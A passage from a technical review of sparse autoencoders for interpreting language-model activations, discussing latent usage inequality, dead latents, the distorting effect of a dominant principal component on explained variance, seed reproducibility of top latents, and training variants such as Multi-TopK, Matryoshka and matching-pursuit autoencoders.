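| Dead latents | 12.0% | 3.1% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.903 | 0.670 |
| Share of the top 10% of latents | 86.1% | 48.2% |
| Entropy, divided by its maximum | 0.755 | 0.899 |

The last three rows use firing rates, so the 86% is a share of all firings. Of the 128 latents active on a typical token in the TopK autoencoder, about 110 are among the 410 that fire most often. Those 410 each fire on 27% of tokens on average, and the others on 0.5%. With the elastic net, the averages are 15% and 1.8%. Dead latents account for very little of the inequality, since leaving them out lowers TopK's Gini coefficient only from 0.90 to 0.89.

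More equal use lowered explained variance by 0.05 on Pythia and by much more on Llama 3.1 8B, where the dictionaries had 131,072 latents. At an L0 of about 128, the elastic net reduced the share of dead latents from TopK's 80% to 39%, but explained variance fell from 0.656 to 0.469. At an L0 of about 32, explained variance fell from 0.505 to 0.199. Chaudhry and colleagues give no Gini coefficients for Llama, but the coefficient can't be lower than the share of dead latents, so TopK's is at least 0.80 at an L0 of about 128.

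Chaudhry and colleagues argue that this inequality reflects redundancy. They say TopK gets its better reconstruction from a small group of very active, nearly identical latents and leaves the rest of the dictionary unused. Their main evidence is the largest cosine between two of TopK's decoder directions on Pythia, which is 0.99 at an L0 of 32, but the elastic net's is almost as high, at 0.96. The 90th percentile of their similarity measure is higher for the elastic net (0.63) than for TopK (0.33). They treat the higher value as an advantage on Pythia, because they say the elastic net spreads the work over groups of related latents, but as a fault on Llama, where TopK has the higher value.

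Similar directions are also not enough to show redundancy. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) points out that a dictionary can afford closely aligned latents if they don't fire on the same input. It measures joint firing with the effective rank of $Z^\top Z$, where each row of $Z$ is the code for one input. If $\tilde\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of this matrix, scaled to add up to 1, the effective rank is

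$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \tilde\lambda_i \ln \tilde\lambda_i\Big) .$$

The effective rank of ten latents is 1 if they always fire together in the same proportions, and 10 if they have equal energy and never fire together. A low effective rank for the most active tenth of TopK's latents would support the redundancy argument far better than the cosine of a single pair.

The reason that the elastic net equalises use is unclear as well. Chaudhry and colleagues say that it penalises busy latents more heavily, but their formula does the opposite. It sets

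$$w_i = \left(\frac{\bar{h}_{\text{ref}}}{\bar{h}_i}\right)^{\gamma},$$

apart from a small constant and limits on the size of the weights. Here $\bar{h}_i$ is the latent's recent average activation and $\bar{h}_{\text{ref}}$ is the average for the most active latents. With $\gamma = 0.5$, as in the Llama experiments, a latent four times less active than the reference gets a weight of 2, while one at the reference level gets a weight of 1.

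The squared penalty is a more likely cause. One latent with an activation of 1 adds 1 to $\sum_i z_i^2$, while two identical latents with activations of 0.5 produce the same output but add only 0.5 in total. The penalty therefore favors splitting work among similar latents, which would also explain the high 90th percentile on Pythia. If this is right, some of the reduction in the Gini coefficient comes from redundancy, with several latents doing the work of one.

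### Why some latents never win under TopK

The TopK rule can produce inequality without any difference in how useful the concepts are. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied latents that never fire. The main cause they found is a large constant offset in the activation vectors, which subtracting the average vector removes. What remains is due to competition between latents for the $k$ places on each input. If $w_i$ now stands for the latent's encoder weights and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the activation vectors, the variance of its pre-activation is

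$$w_i^\top \Sigma\, w_i .$$

Latents aligned with the directions of highest variance have the most variable pre-activations, so they reach the top $k$ most easily.

An extreme case shows how this can keep some latents from ever firing. Suppose the vectors vary along only one direction, by an amount $s$, and three latents have pre-activations of $0.6s$, $0.3s$ and $0.1s$. The first is the largest whenever $s$ is positive, and all three are negative when $s$ is negative. With $k=1$, only the first ever fires, even though the other two respond to the same signal.

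Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, comes close to this case, because 4 of its 4,096 principal components contain 99% of the variance. Simon and colleagues gave an untrained TopK autoencoder 8,192 latents with $k=64$, and 96% of them were dead, meaning they never fired on 100,000 test inputs. Subtracting the average vector reduced the dead share to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. The median variance of pre-activations was 2.9 times as high for latents that fired as for dead ones.

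To test the explanation, Simon and colleagues gradually equalised the variances of the principal components by replacing each variance $\lambda$ with $\lambda^{1-\alpha}$. The share of dead latents in the untrained autoencoder fell steadily as $\alpha$ rose and reached zero at about 0.6, well before the variances were equal. This is good evidence that unequal variance causes latents to be dead at the start of training. The drawback of full equalisation, known as whitening, is that the autoencoder must then reconstruct minor directions as faithfully as major ones.

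How far this explains inequality in language models is less certain. Simon and colleagues trained autoencoders without dead latents on every language model they tried, so the 80% on Llama was probably avoidable, although that dictionary was 16 times as large. Chaudhry and colleagues also trained TopK without the extra loss term that revives dead latents, and started the decoder bias at zero instead of at the average vector. A milder form of the same competition could make some latents fire more often than others without silencing any, but Simon and colleagues counted only latents that never fire.

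### Some concepts really are more common

Equal use would be a strange goal if some concepts are more common than others. A latent for commas should fire more often than one for a rare disease. In the artificial data of the benchmark *SynthSAEBench* (2026), feature probabilities follow a Zipf law by default, because earlier work found power laws in the frequencies of concepts in natural data. According to the paper, very frequent features dominate the reconstruction loss and very rare ones are hard to learn. With such unequal frequencies, even an autoencoder with one latent per concept would have a high Gini coefficient.

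In one of the autoencoders Ayonrinde studied, latent $i$ fires on the $m_i$ tokens in each batch where its pre-activation is largest, so Ayonrinde had to decide in advance how equal the firing rates should be. One argument for equal rates is that each firing then carries the most information about the token, provided that all latents are equally informative. Ayonrinde instead chose unequal rates that follow a Zipf curve, to keep the distribution found in existing autoencoders. Because that curve describes how those autoencoders use their latents rather than how common the concepts are, the choice is not independent evidence that the inequality is correct.

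A rough calculation shows how much inequality a Zipf law would produce in the Pythia experiment. Suppose 4,096 latents have firing rates proportional to $1/\text{rank}$, capped at 100% of tokens, with an average of 128 active per token. The busiest tenth would then account for about 63% of firings. With an exponent of 1.2, the top of the range that Peter and Søgaard found, they would account for about 73%. TopK's 86% is above both figures, and the elastic net's 48% is below both. If concepts in text follow such a law and each has one latent, firing rates are too unequal under TopK and too equal under the elastic net. However, both exponents describe latents of TopK autoencoders, and nobody knows the true exponent for a language model's concepts.

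A concept may also have more than one latent. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers concepts that occupy a curve or surface instead of a single direction, so that adding latents keeps improving the approximation. Suppose the $i$-th most common concept has a frequency $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and its error with $n$ latents is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. The lowest total error for a fixed number of latents comes from giving each concept

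$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

latents. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, latents pile up on the common concepts, and a dictionary of $N$ latents covers only about $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ concepts. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a dictionary ten times as large covers 5.6 times as many.

This piling up makes firing rates look more equal. In the same example, the frequency of concepts falls as $i^{-2}$ and the number of latents per concept as $i^{-1.33}$. If exactly one of a concept's latents fires each time the concept appears, the firing rate per latent falls only as $i^{-0.67}$. A dictionary can therefore have a moderate Gini coefficient when it has many latents for a few common concepts and none for the rare ones.

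## How does one dominant direction distort the measurement?

Explained variance sums squared errors over all directions of the activation vector, so a direction with most of the variance gets most of the weight. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component (PC1) had between 70 and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. On vectors like these, a concentration ratio mainly measures how the autoencoder reconstructs PC1. The ratio can be close to 1 or 0 whatever the latents do in the other directions.

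### A few tokens with very long vectors

The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector. They occur only at a few tokens, often the first one in a text. According to earlier research summarised by Delisle and Tan, early feed-forward layers write these values, which depend little on the text. They help create attention sinks, tokens that receive much of the model's attention almost regardless of their meaning.

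A few tokens can account for most of the variance because variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose 1% of tokens lie at 100 along one direction, the other 99% lie at 0, and all other directions together have a variance of 3. The variance along the first direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 100², or 99, which is 97% of the total of 102. Subtracting the mean vector prevented many dead latents in the experiments by Simon and colleagues, but it doesn't change these variances, because they are already measured around the mean.

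In GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, nearly all of the effect comes from the first token. Without it, PC1's share of the variance drops from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama. But the share stays at 92% in Pythia-1.4B and at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, so leaving out the first token is not a general solution. PC1's share also varies by layer. In Pythia-160M, it is 5% at the input, about 93% at layers 3 to 5, and 64% at the last layer. In untrained copies of the model, it never exceeds about 5%, so the dominance develops during training.

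### Splitting the unexplained variance

Let $v_1$ be the unit vector along PC1 and $e = x - \hat{x}$ the reconstruction error. The part of $e$ along $v_1$ is perpendicular to the rest, so their squared lengths add up:

$$\mathbb{E}\|e\|^2 = \mathbb{E}(v_1\cdot e)^2 + \mathbb{E}\|e_\perp\|^2 .$$

Write $U$ for the unexplained fraction of the total variance, $U_1$ for the same fraction computed along PC1 only, and $U_\perp$ for the fraction computed on everything else. If PC1 has a share $w_1$ of the variance, dividing the equation by the total variance gives

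$$U = w_1 U_1 + (1-w_1)\,U_\perp .$$

Delisle and Tan's autoencoders rebuild PC1 so well that it accounts for less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping the first term leaves

$$\frac{U_\perp}{U} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1} .$$

This approximation was accurate to within 0.2% on all nine models for which they measured it. The following figures are for TopK autoencoders with $k=64$ and four times as many latents as the vector has dimensions:

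| Model | PC1's share of variance | Explained variance, total | Explained variance outside PC1 | $U_\perp/U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.9996 | 0.670 | 890 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.996 | 0.859 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.992 | 0.745 | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.991 | 0.774 | 26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.953 | 0.792 | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.933 | 0.783 | 3.3 |

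On Qwen, the autoencoder has the best total score in the table, explaining 99.96% of the variance, but the worst score outside PC1, where it misses 33%. Gemma-2-9B has the worst total score but does better than Qwen, Llama and Pythia outside PC1. Comparing total explained variance between models or layers can therefore be misleading. Two autoencoders for the same vectors have the same $w_1$, so they rank in the same order on both scores as long as each rebuilds PC1 almost perfectly.

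The factor also depends on how researchers prepare the data. The GPT-2 autoencoders of Gao and colleagues take vectors scaled to length one as input, which removes most of the difference between massive and ordinary tokens. For one of these autoencoders, Delisle and Tan found a factor of 10.9 on the original vectors but 1.03 on the scaled ones, so PC1 probably had little influence on OpenAI's recovery curves. For a public Pythia-160M autoencoder, the factor was 8.1 on passages of 128 tokens and 1.5 on passages of 2,049, where first tokens are rarer.

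### A ratio near 1 without any content

Suppose PC1 holds 97% of the variance ($w_1 = 0.97$) and the top few latents reconstruct PC1 perfectly but nothing else. Their explained variance is 0.97. If the full code also explains 85% of the remaining variance, its explained variance is 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.85 = 0.9955. The concentration ratio is then 0.97 / 0.9955 ≈ 0.974, even though the top latents explain none of the variance outside PC1. $m_{90}$ would include no other latents.

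If the top latents captured PC1 but contributed nothing outside it, the ratio would already be 0.974. It would rise only to 0.987 if they also supplied half of what the full code explains outside PC1, and to 1 if they supplied all of it. With Qwen's figures, the same range runs from 0.999 to 1.

Such a ratio also depends mostly on very few tokens. In the example with 1% of tokens at a distance of 100, those tokens contribute about 98 of the 102 units of variance. The other 99% have little effect on the ratio, even though someone reading the labels of the strongest latents spends nearly all their time on them. Computing explained variance for each input and then averaging, as Dhimoïla and colleagues do, would give every token the same weight.

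A dominant direction probably isn't the reason ten latents explained 84% of the variance in Munigety's GPT-2 study. The study took every vector from the last word of a prompt, and GPT-2's first principal component accounts for little of the variance when first tokens are excluded.

### The same direction rebuilt by two latents

PC1 can also make a code look much less concentrated than it is elsewhere. Let $v$ be a unit vector along PC1 and $u$ any unit vector perpendicular to it. Two latents can have the directions

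$$d_\pm = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u ,$$

which lie at an angle $\theta$ on either side of $v$. If both have an activation of $1/(2\cos\theta)$, their sideways parts cancel and their sum is exactly $v$. At 60 degrees, both activations are 1. Keeping only one latent then leaves the error

$$v - d_+ = \tfrac{1}{2}\,v - \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\,u ,$$

which has a squared length of 1/4 + 3/4 = 1. Assume the mean vector and the decoder bias are both zero. The input itself also has a squared length of 1, so the top latent has an explained variance of 0, no better than using no latents. A single latent aligned with $v$ would have an explained variance of 1. The pair is the earlier example of two partly cancelling latents, now with a cosine of −0.5 between them. At 80 degrees they cancel more strongly, and one latent alone has an explained variance of about −7.3.

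With $w_1 = 0.97$, the top latent's concentration ratio could thus be 0.974 or 0 for two codes that produce the same full reconstruction. Both codes have the same TopK loss if the two latents fit within the $k$ places. There are infinitely many such pairs, because $u$ can point in any direction perpendicular to $v$. If one training run uses $u$ and another uses a direction perpendicular to both $u$ and $v$, each latent in the first run has a cosine of only 0.25 with each one in the second. An L1 penalty does distinguish a pair from a single aligned latent, because at 60 degrees the pair's activations sum to 2, while the aligned latent's activation is 1.

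Cancellation of this kind is common in the autoencoders that Delisle and Tan trained. For latents with unusually high alignment with PC1, they removed the PC1 component from each contribution, then compared the sum of the remainders' squared lengths with the squared length of their sum. The sum of squared lengths was 1.9 times as large as the squared length of the sum in Gemma-2-9B and 457 times as large in Qwen-2.5-7B. For random sets of latents, the two were about equal. The CLIP autoencoders of Dhimoïla and colleagues showed little sign of cancellation, so findings for one kind of vector may not hold for another.

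### Top latents that change with the seed

If each training run rebuilds PC1 with a different set of latents, those latents should be hard to find in another run. Delisle and Tan tested this by training several autoencoders per model, usually five, with different random seeds. They ranked the latents by how much worse the language model predicted text when each one was set to zero in the reconstruction. When comparing two autoencoders, they counted a latent as shared if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of some latent in the other.

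| Model | Shared, whole dictionary | Shared, top 50 | Top 50 without PC1-aligned latents | Top 50 after training without PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 48% | 6% | 95% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 47% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 63% | 6% | 90% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58% | 87% | 96% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 92% | 92% | 94.5% |

In Qwen, GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, about 47 of the 50 most damaging latents had no counterpart in another run, far more than among 50 latents chosen at random. In the two Gemma models, where PC1 is least dominant, the most damaging latents were more likely than random ones to have a counterpart. Across all ten models, the number of top-50 latents with a counterpart fell as PC1's share of the variance rose, with a correlation of −0.93.

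The missing counterparts are mostly latents partly aligned with PC1. Delisle and Tan measure alignment by the squared cosine between a latent's decoder direction and PC1. Latents with an alignment below 0.01 recur about as often as latents in the dictionary overall. Each model has 38 to 106 latents with intermediate alignment, about 1% of those that fire. Delisle and Tan call these latents tiles because together they cover PC1, and at most 2.6% of the tiles recur. A few dictionaries have one or two latents with an alignment of at least 0.6, and these recur in every run.

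Much of the damage from removing a tile comes from breaking the cancellation described above. In GPT-2, removing only the part of each top-50 latent's contribution perpendicular to PC1 caused 97.5% as much damage as removing the whole contribution, even though it left the reconstruction along PC1 intact. Zeroing a tile therefore exaggerates how much information it carries. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced a latent's positive activations with other positive activations of the same latent, 83% of the top 50 were shared in GPT-2, but only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B. A partial reconstruction also sets latents to zero, so the same broken cancellation can affect a recovery curve.

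Concentration ratios rank latents by activation, and Delisle and Tan don't report how many latents are shared between seeds under that ranking. We can therefore only infer that the strongest latents are also the ones that change with the seed, but two of their other measurements support this. The first used a crosscoder, an autoencoder that takes two activation vectors and reconstructs both. They gave it two identical copies of Pythia-1.4B's vectors, which makes it much like an ordinary autoencoder, and ranked its latents by their average leave-one-out contribution to the reconstruction. Only 2.7% of the top 50 were shared between seeds, compared with 67% of the whole dictionary.

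The other measurement counts the active latents whose alignment with PC1 is at least 0.01. On GPT-2 tokens with very long vectors, which are 1.4% of all its tokens, about 63 of the 64 active latents meet this threshold, so nearly all of the strongest latents must meet it too. On GPT-2's other tokens, only about 3 of the 64 do, and whether those three are among the strongest is unknown. In Qwen, about 27 of the 64 meet the threshold even on ordinary tokens.

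GPT-2's TopK autoencoders may be closer to the 60-degree pair than to the single aligned latent, because so many latents are active on the massive tokens. But if one of those 63 latents has most of the energy, a few could still rebuild PC1. Only a recovery curve could distinguish these two cases, and Delisle and Tan do not report one.

### A penalty, a better start or no PC1 at all

If tiling arises because the TopK loss is the same for different ways of rebuilding PC1, adding an L1 penalty should reduce the disagreement between seeds. Delisle and Tan added one to the TopK loss on GPT-2 and trained five seeds at each of four penalty strengths. The proportion of the top 50 latents that seeds shared rose from 6% to 95%, while L0 fell only from 64.0 to 63.5 and the error outside PC1 changed by less than 1%. ReLU autoencoders, which already have an L1 penalty, shared 95 to 100% of their top 50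 in all eight models tested.

However, the penalty did not replace the tiles with one aligned latent. The number of latents with an alignment between 0.01 and 0.3 rose from 65 to about 1,300, and these still made up 73% of the top 50. They also became more reproducible, as the share of them that were shared rose from 3% to 72%. The experiment supports the idea that the loss leaves the choice open, but it does not show that the penalty concentrates PC1 in fewer latents. Too strong a penalty can also shut down almost the whole code, as the strongest one did in a separate ten-seed experiment that limited the size of gradients, leaving an L0 of 0.05.

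Starting one latent along PC1, but letting it move during training, came closer to producing a single aligned latent. Over ten seeds on GPT-2, the median number of tiles fell from 65 to 1 and sharing rose from 5.5% to 68%. Reconstruction outside PC1 became slightly worse, with the unexplained fraction rising from 0.149 to 0.165.

Delisle and Tan recommend a method they call bypass, which subtracts each vector's component along PC1, trains the autoencoder on the remainder, and adds the component back before passing the reconstruction to the language model. Bypass raised sharing to at least 73% in all the models they tested. It also lowered the unexplained fraction outside PC1, by 34% on Qwen and by 0.8 to 4.9% on the other models. The extra number that bypass stores per token doesn't explain the gain on Qwen, because bypass kept 99.4% of that improvement when it used 63 active latents plus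 the PC1 component.

A simpler method leaves the autoencoder as it is and excludes from the ranking any latent with an alignment of at least 0.01. This removes 0.7 to 3.9% of the latents that fire and raises sharing about as much as bypass does. Zeroing a single latent from the remaining top 50 also does less damage. On GPT-2, it raises the language model's loss by 0.013 on average, down from 0.097 and close to the 0.014 for bypass.

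### Paired latents and stable latents

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied dense latents (those that fire on more than 10% of tokens), mainly in the Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B. Many of these latents form pairs with nearly opposite directions. Activations can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. In each layer, one such pair reconstructed most of PC1, with cosines above 0.75, while the other dense latents were largely unrelated to PC1. Changing the L0 or dictionary size did not remove this pair or add many more like it.

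Opposite latents of this kind affect concentration differently from the pair at 60 degrees. Normally only one is active on a given token, and it can rebuild a large part of PC1. A latent with a cosine of exactly 0.75 with PC1 can remove at most 0.75², or 56%, of the squared length of a vector along PC1. If PC1 has most of the variance, the concentration ratio at $m=1$ will be high.

Sun and colleagues argue that dense latents reflect the network rather than a fault in training. They removed the directions spanned by the dense latents at one late layer and trained a new autoencoder, which learned almost no dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents had no such effect. This is consistent with the tiling results, since PC1 is a real direction and only its division among latents is arbitrary. PC1 may also have a different origin in their study, because Gemma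 Scope leaves out special tokens such as the one that marks the start of a text. Without those tokens, PC1 accounts for only about 15% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's middle layer.

Latents that rebuild massive activations are not always dense. In Llama 3.1 8B, the tiles fire almost exclusively on the first token, so a search for latents that fire often would miss them, even though they can dominate the pooled explained variance.

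In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) conclude that stable latents carry most of the signal, which seems to conflict with Delisle and Tan's conclusion. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents and $k=64$, and used the same cosine threshold of 0.7 as Delisle and Tan. They called a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable. They then set random samples of each kind to zero, taking four times as many unstable latents because these fire less often. Removing the stable latents lowered explained variance and worsened the language model's predictions far more than removing the unstable ones.

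If unstable tiles rebuilt a PC1 with 97% of the variance, removing large numbers of unstable latents should have destroyed the reconstruction. PC1 was probably less dominant in this experiment. The autoencoders explained 89.2% of the variance, whereas rebuilding such a PC1 would explain at least 97%. That 89.2% is much closer to the 85.9% that Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 autoencoders explain outside PC1 than to the 99.6% they explain in total. The vectors in the two studies come from neighbouring layers, so the difference may be due to the proportion of first tokens or to how the data was prepared.

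The results agree once PC1 is bypassed. Delisle and Tan's ten most damaging latents then recur 1.4 to 2.0 times as often as latents in the dictionary as a whole. Even without the bypass, the inversion affects only the very top of the ranking. In GPT-2, 60% of the top 300 latents are shared, compared with 47% of the whole dictionary. Stable latents can therefore contribute most overall, while a few dozen unstable ones dominate the measurements wherever PC1 is large.

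Removing PC1 may leave other ambiguities of this kind. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents, whose individual directions change between runs, lie in a lower-dimensional part of the space that recurs. They reproduced this with artificial vectors in 32 dimensions, where 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a shared plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. In such a plane, as along PC1, different runs may need different numbers of strong latents to rebuild the same vector.

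### Measuring concentration without PC1

The correction is to compute explained variance only on what remains after removing PC1. If $Q$ is the operation that subtracts a vector's component along $v_1$, then

$$\text{EV}_\perp(m) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\|Q(x-\hat{x}_m)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|Q(x-\bar{x})\|^2}, \qquad C_\perp(m) = \frac{\text{EV}_\perp(m)}{\text{EV}_\perp(\text{all})} .$$

For the top latents that rebuild only PC1, $C_\perp$ is 0/0.85 = 0, instead of 0.974. On Pythia-160M, removing PC1 alone raised sharing among the top 50 from 4% to 86%. Removing up to 49 more components made little difference, so removing one may often be enough.

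This formula alone does not fix the measurement for a tiled code. Dropping one latent of the 60-degree pair leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, and $Q$ does not remove it. With $w_1 = 0.97$, this adds an error of 3/4 × 0.97, or 0.73, to directions whose variance is only 0.03, so $\text{EV}_\perp(1)$ would be about −24.

One way to avoid this is to keep every latent with an alignment of at least 0.01 in all partial reconstructions and to rank and count only the others. The kept latents' components perpendicular to the dominant direction then still cancel, and the curve shows how the other latents share the rest of the reconstruction. The curve no longer starts from the bias alone, so the right ratio is the one that subtracts the starting point. Another way is to leave massive tokens out of the test. In an early layer of Qwen3-8B, excluding vectors more than ten times the median length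 removed 0.8% of tokens and reduced PC1's share from 99.7% to 2.9%. A third option is to measure an autoencoder trained with bypass, but its curve describes a different dictionary.

PC1 should still appear in the results, because the language model uses it. Replacing the component along PC1 with its overall average raised GPT-2's loss from 3.93 to 4.73, while replacing it with the average for each token position left the loss at 3.93. In GPT-2, PC1 apparently contributes little beyond a token's position. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the same two replacements raised the loss from 2.58 to 8.44 and 4.44, respectively, so position accounts for only part of PC1's role. A concentration figure should therefore come with $w_1$, the number of latents that rebuild PC1, and the ratio for everything else.

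## Can training make the code more or less concentrated?

The main loss of a TopK autoencoder depends only on the recovery curve's value at $m=k$. The rest of the curve is a by-product of the encoder and dictionary that minimize the error at that point, so two autoencoders with the same loss can have curves as different as those of A and B. The most direct way to change the curve through training is to include more of its points in the loss.

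### Several budgets in one loss

Gao and colleagues did this with Multi-TopK. Let $L(m)$ be the squared error when the autoencoder keeps its $m$ largest activations. Ordinary TopK training minimises $L(k)$, while one version of Multi-TopK minimises

$$L(k) + \tfrac{1}{8}\,L(4k) .$$

With $k=32$, the decoder rebuilds each input twice, once from 32 latents and once from 128. The latents ranked 33rd to 128th now affect the loss, so the loss rises when one of them is active only because its direction overlaps with one already in the sum. In the earlier example, the input is made of one true direction that overlaps slightly with 100 others. With $k=1$, the term $L(4)$ includes three of the spurious latents, which raise the squared error from 0 to about 0.77. Even at a weight of 1/8, this error pushes training toward lower activations for those latents.

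The extra term was enough to make the code progressive at every $m$, including values above $4k$. It also removed most of the difference between keeping a fixed number of latents and using a threshold, so the same autoencoder can work with either rule. But the error at $m=k$ was slightly higher than with ordinary TopK.

This version does little for someone who reads only the top few labels, because neither loss term measures the reconstruction error with fewer than $k$ latents. Strengthening the first few latents directly would require loss terms that do.

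In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) used many more budgets. They trained autoencoders with 6,144 latents on CLIP's image vectors, which have 768 entries. Their loss adds up the errors with 64, 128 and so on up to all 6,144 latents, using either equal weights or weights that fall as the budget grows. They call the result a Matryoshka autoencoder, but the loss has the same form as Multi-TopK's. After training, they dropped the TopK rule and kept every positive activation.

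Besides explained variance, they measured how well the codes preserve CLIP's neighbourhoods. Their alignment score is high when images with similar CLIP vectors also have similar codes, and it considers only each image's ten nearest neighbours. The table gives the results for the full codes on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, except for the last column, which counts dead latents on the separate set of images used for training:

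| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Alignment | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, L1 penalty 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.822 | 0 |
| ReLU, L1 penalty 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.781 | 0 |
| TopK, $k=64$ | 0.828 | 0.762 | 335 |
| TopK, $k=256$ | 0.989 | 0.874 | 296 |
| Matryoshka, equal weights | 0.998 | 0.848 | 22 |
| Matryoshka, falling weights | 0.993 | 0.809 | 4 |

Zaigrajew and colleagues then kept only the $m$ largest activations for each image and plotted both scores against $m$. TopK autoencoders trained with $k=32$ and $k=64$ stopped improving shortly after $m$ passed $k$. The ReLU autoencoders kept improving but reconstructed worse when $m$ was small. With very few latents, the Matryoshka autoencoders had slightly higher error than TopK with $k=32$, but as $m$ grew, their error soon fell below ReLU's and below the lowest error TopK reached. Their alignment was higher than that of ReLU and of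 TopK with $k=32$ once $m$ exceeded about 10.

The extra budgets therefore helped only after the first few latents, as one would expect from a loss whose smallest budget is 64.

The full Matryoshka codes are also hardly sparse. The reported proportions of zeros imply about 1,050 active latents per image with falling weights and about 1,550 with equal weights, more than the vector has entries. These numbers may be too high, because the same table implies about 300 active latents for TopK with $k=64$. But if they are roughly right, an explained variance above 0.99 is unimpressive, and only the truncated code is short enough to read.

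The high explained variance of the full code also lowers the concentration ratio, even where the top latents explain as much as TopK's do.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also capped activations at $c$ by replacing each $z$ with $c\tanh(z/c)$. If all decoder directions have the same norm, a single latent can no longer reconstruct much of a long vector, so the cap should make the code less concentrated. With falling weights, the cap lowered explained variance only from 0.993 to 0.990 and raised alignment from 0.809 to 0.839. Only a recovery curve could show whether it also spread the reconstruction over more latents.

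### Nested dictionaries

Peter and Søgaard compared pruned dictionaries with Matryoshka autoencoders, which use nested dictionaries. Each smaller reconstruction uses a prefix of the dictionary (the first latents in a fixed order) rather than the latents most active on the input. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) developed this design in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. The prefix lengths are either fixed before training or drawn at random for each batch.

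A prefix can leave out the most active latents on an input. Suppose an input differs from the mean by $4d_{900} + 2d_{20} + d_{50}$, where the three directions are orthonormal, and the first 100 latents form a prefix. The strongest latent, 900, explains 16/21 of the variation, or 76%. The prefix doesn't include it, so it explains only 5/21, or 24%. Training a prefix to reconstruct well therefore doesn't directly reward a code for carrying most of an input in its strongest latents, wherever they are in the dictionary.

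Matryoshka training may even make the code for one input less concentrated. Bussmann and colleagues designed it to prevent absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on an input that has a more specific latent. In a small language model trained on children's stories, a dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the corresponding latent for female words no longer fired on it.

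Suppose the vector for "Lily" differs from the mean by $f + l$, where $f$ and $l$ are orthonormal directions for female words and for this name. With absorption, the latent for "Lily" can have the direction $(f+l)/\sqrt{2}$ and reconstruct the vector alone. Without absorption, one latent supplies $f$ and another supplies $l$, so the top latent explains only half of the squared distance from the mean. Bussmann and colleagues observed both kinds of code when they trained autoencoders on artificial data with a tree of features. In the ordinary autoencoder, the latent for a parent feature was inactive whenever a child feature was present, while in the Matryoshka autoencoder it stayed active alongside the child's latent.

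Preventing absorption thus requires an extra active latent, which probably contributes to the slightly higher reconstruction error on Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 40. Prefix training moves importance to the early latents, so it can raise concentration across the dictionary while lowering the strongest latent's share on a given input.

### Choosing latents one at a time

Matching pursuit changes the encoder instead of adding terms to the loss. If $r$ is the current residual and $d$ the direction that best matches it, of length one, the latent's activation is $a = r\cdot d$ and the new residual is $r' = r - a\,d$. The new residual is orthogonal to $d$, since

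$$r'\cdot d = r\cdot d - a\,(d\cdot d) = a - a = 0 .$$

The old residual is therefore the sum of two perpendicular parts, $r'$ and $a\,d$, and by Pythagoras

$$\|r'\|^2 = \|r\|^2 - a^2 .$$

A step can't increase the error, and it leaves the error unchanged only if the chosen direction is orthogonal to the residual. The identity holds for every input and any number of steps, even if that is more than the encoder used in training.

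It also makes the recovery curve easy to compute. After $m$ steps, the squared error has fallen by exactly $a_1^2 + \dots + a_m^2$, even if the chosen directions overlap. The energy share of the first $m$ steps therefore equals their share of the total error reduction. An encoder that computes all activations at once has this property only under much stricter conditions.

How quickly the curve rises depends on the dictionary. If at every step some dictionary direction has a cosine of at least $\mu$ with the residual, the error after $m$ steps is at most $(1-\mu^2)^m$ times the original. For $\mu=0.3$, each step removes at least 9% of the remaining error, and at most 39% of the original error remains after ten steps.

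*From Flat to Hierarchical* tested matching-pursuit autoencoders on several vision models, with dictionaries 25 times as wide as the vectors. When the number of active latents changed after training, only the matching-pursuit autoencoder's reconstruction kept improving with every additional latent. On vectors from DINOv2, an image model, TopK autoencoders could get worse when the number differed from the trained $k$, and ReLU autoencoders levelled off once no positive activations remained. Among autoencoders trained for various sparsity levels, matching pursuit also explained more variance than the other designs with the same number of latents.

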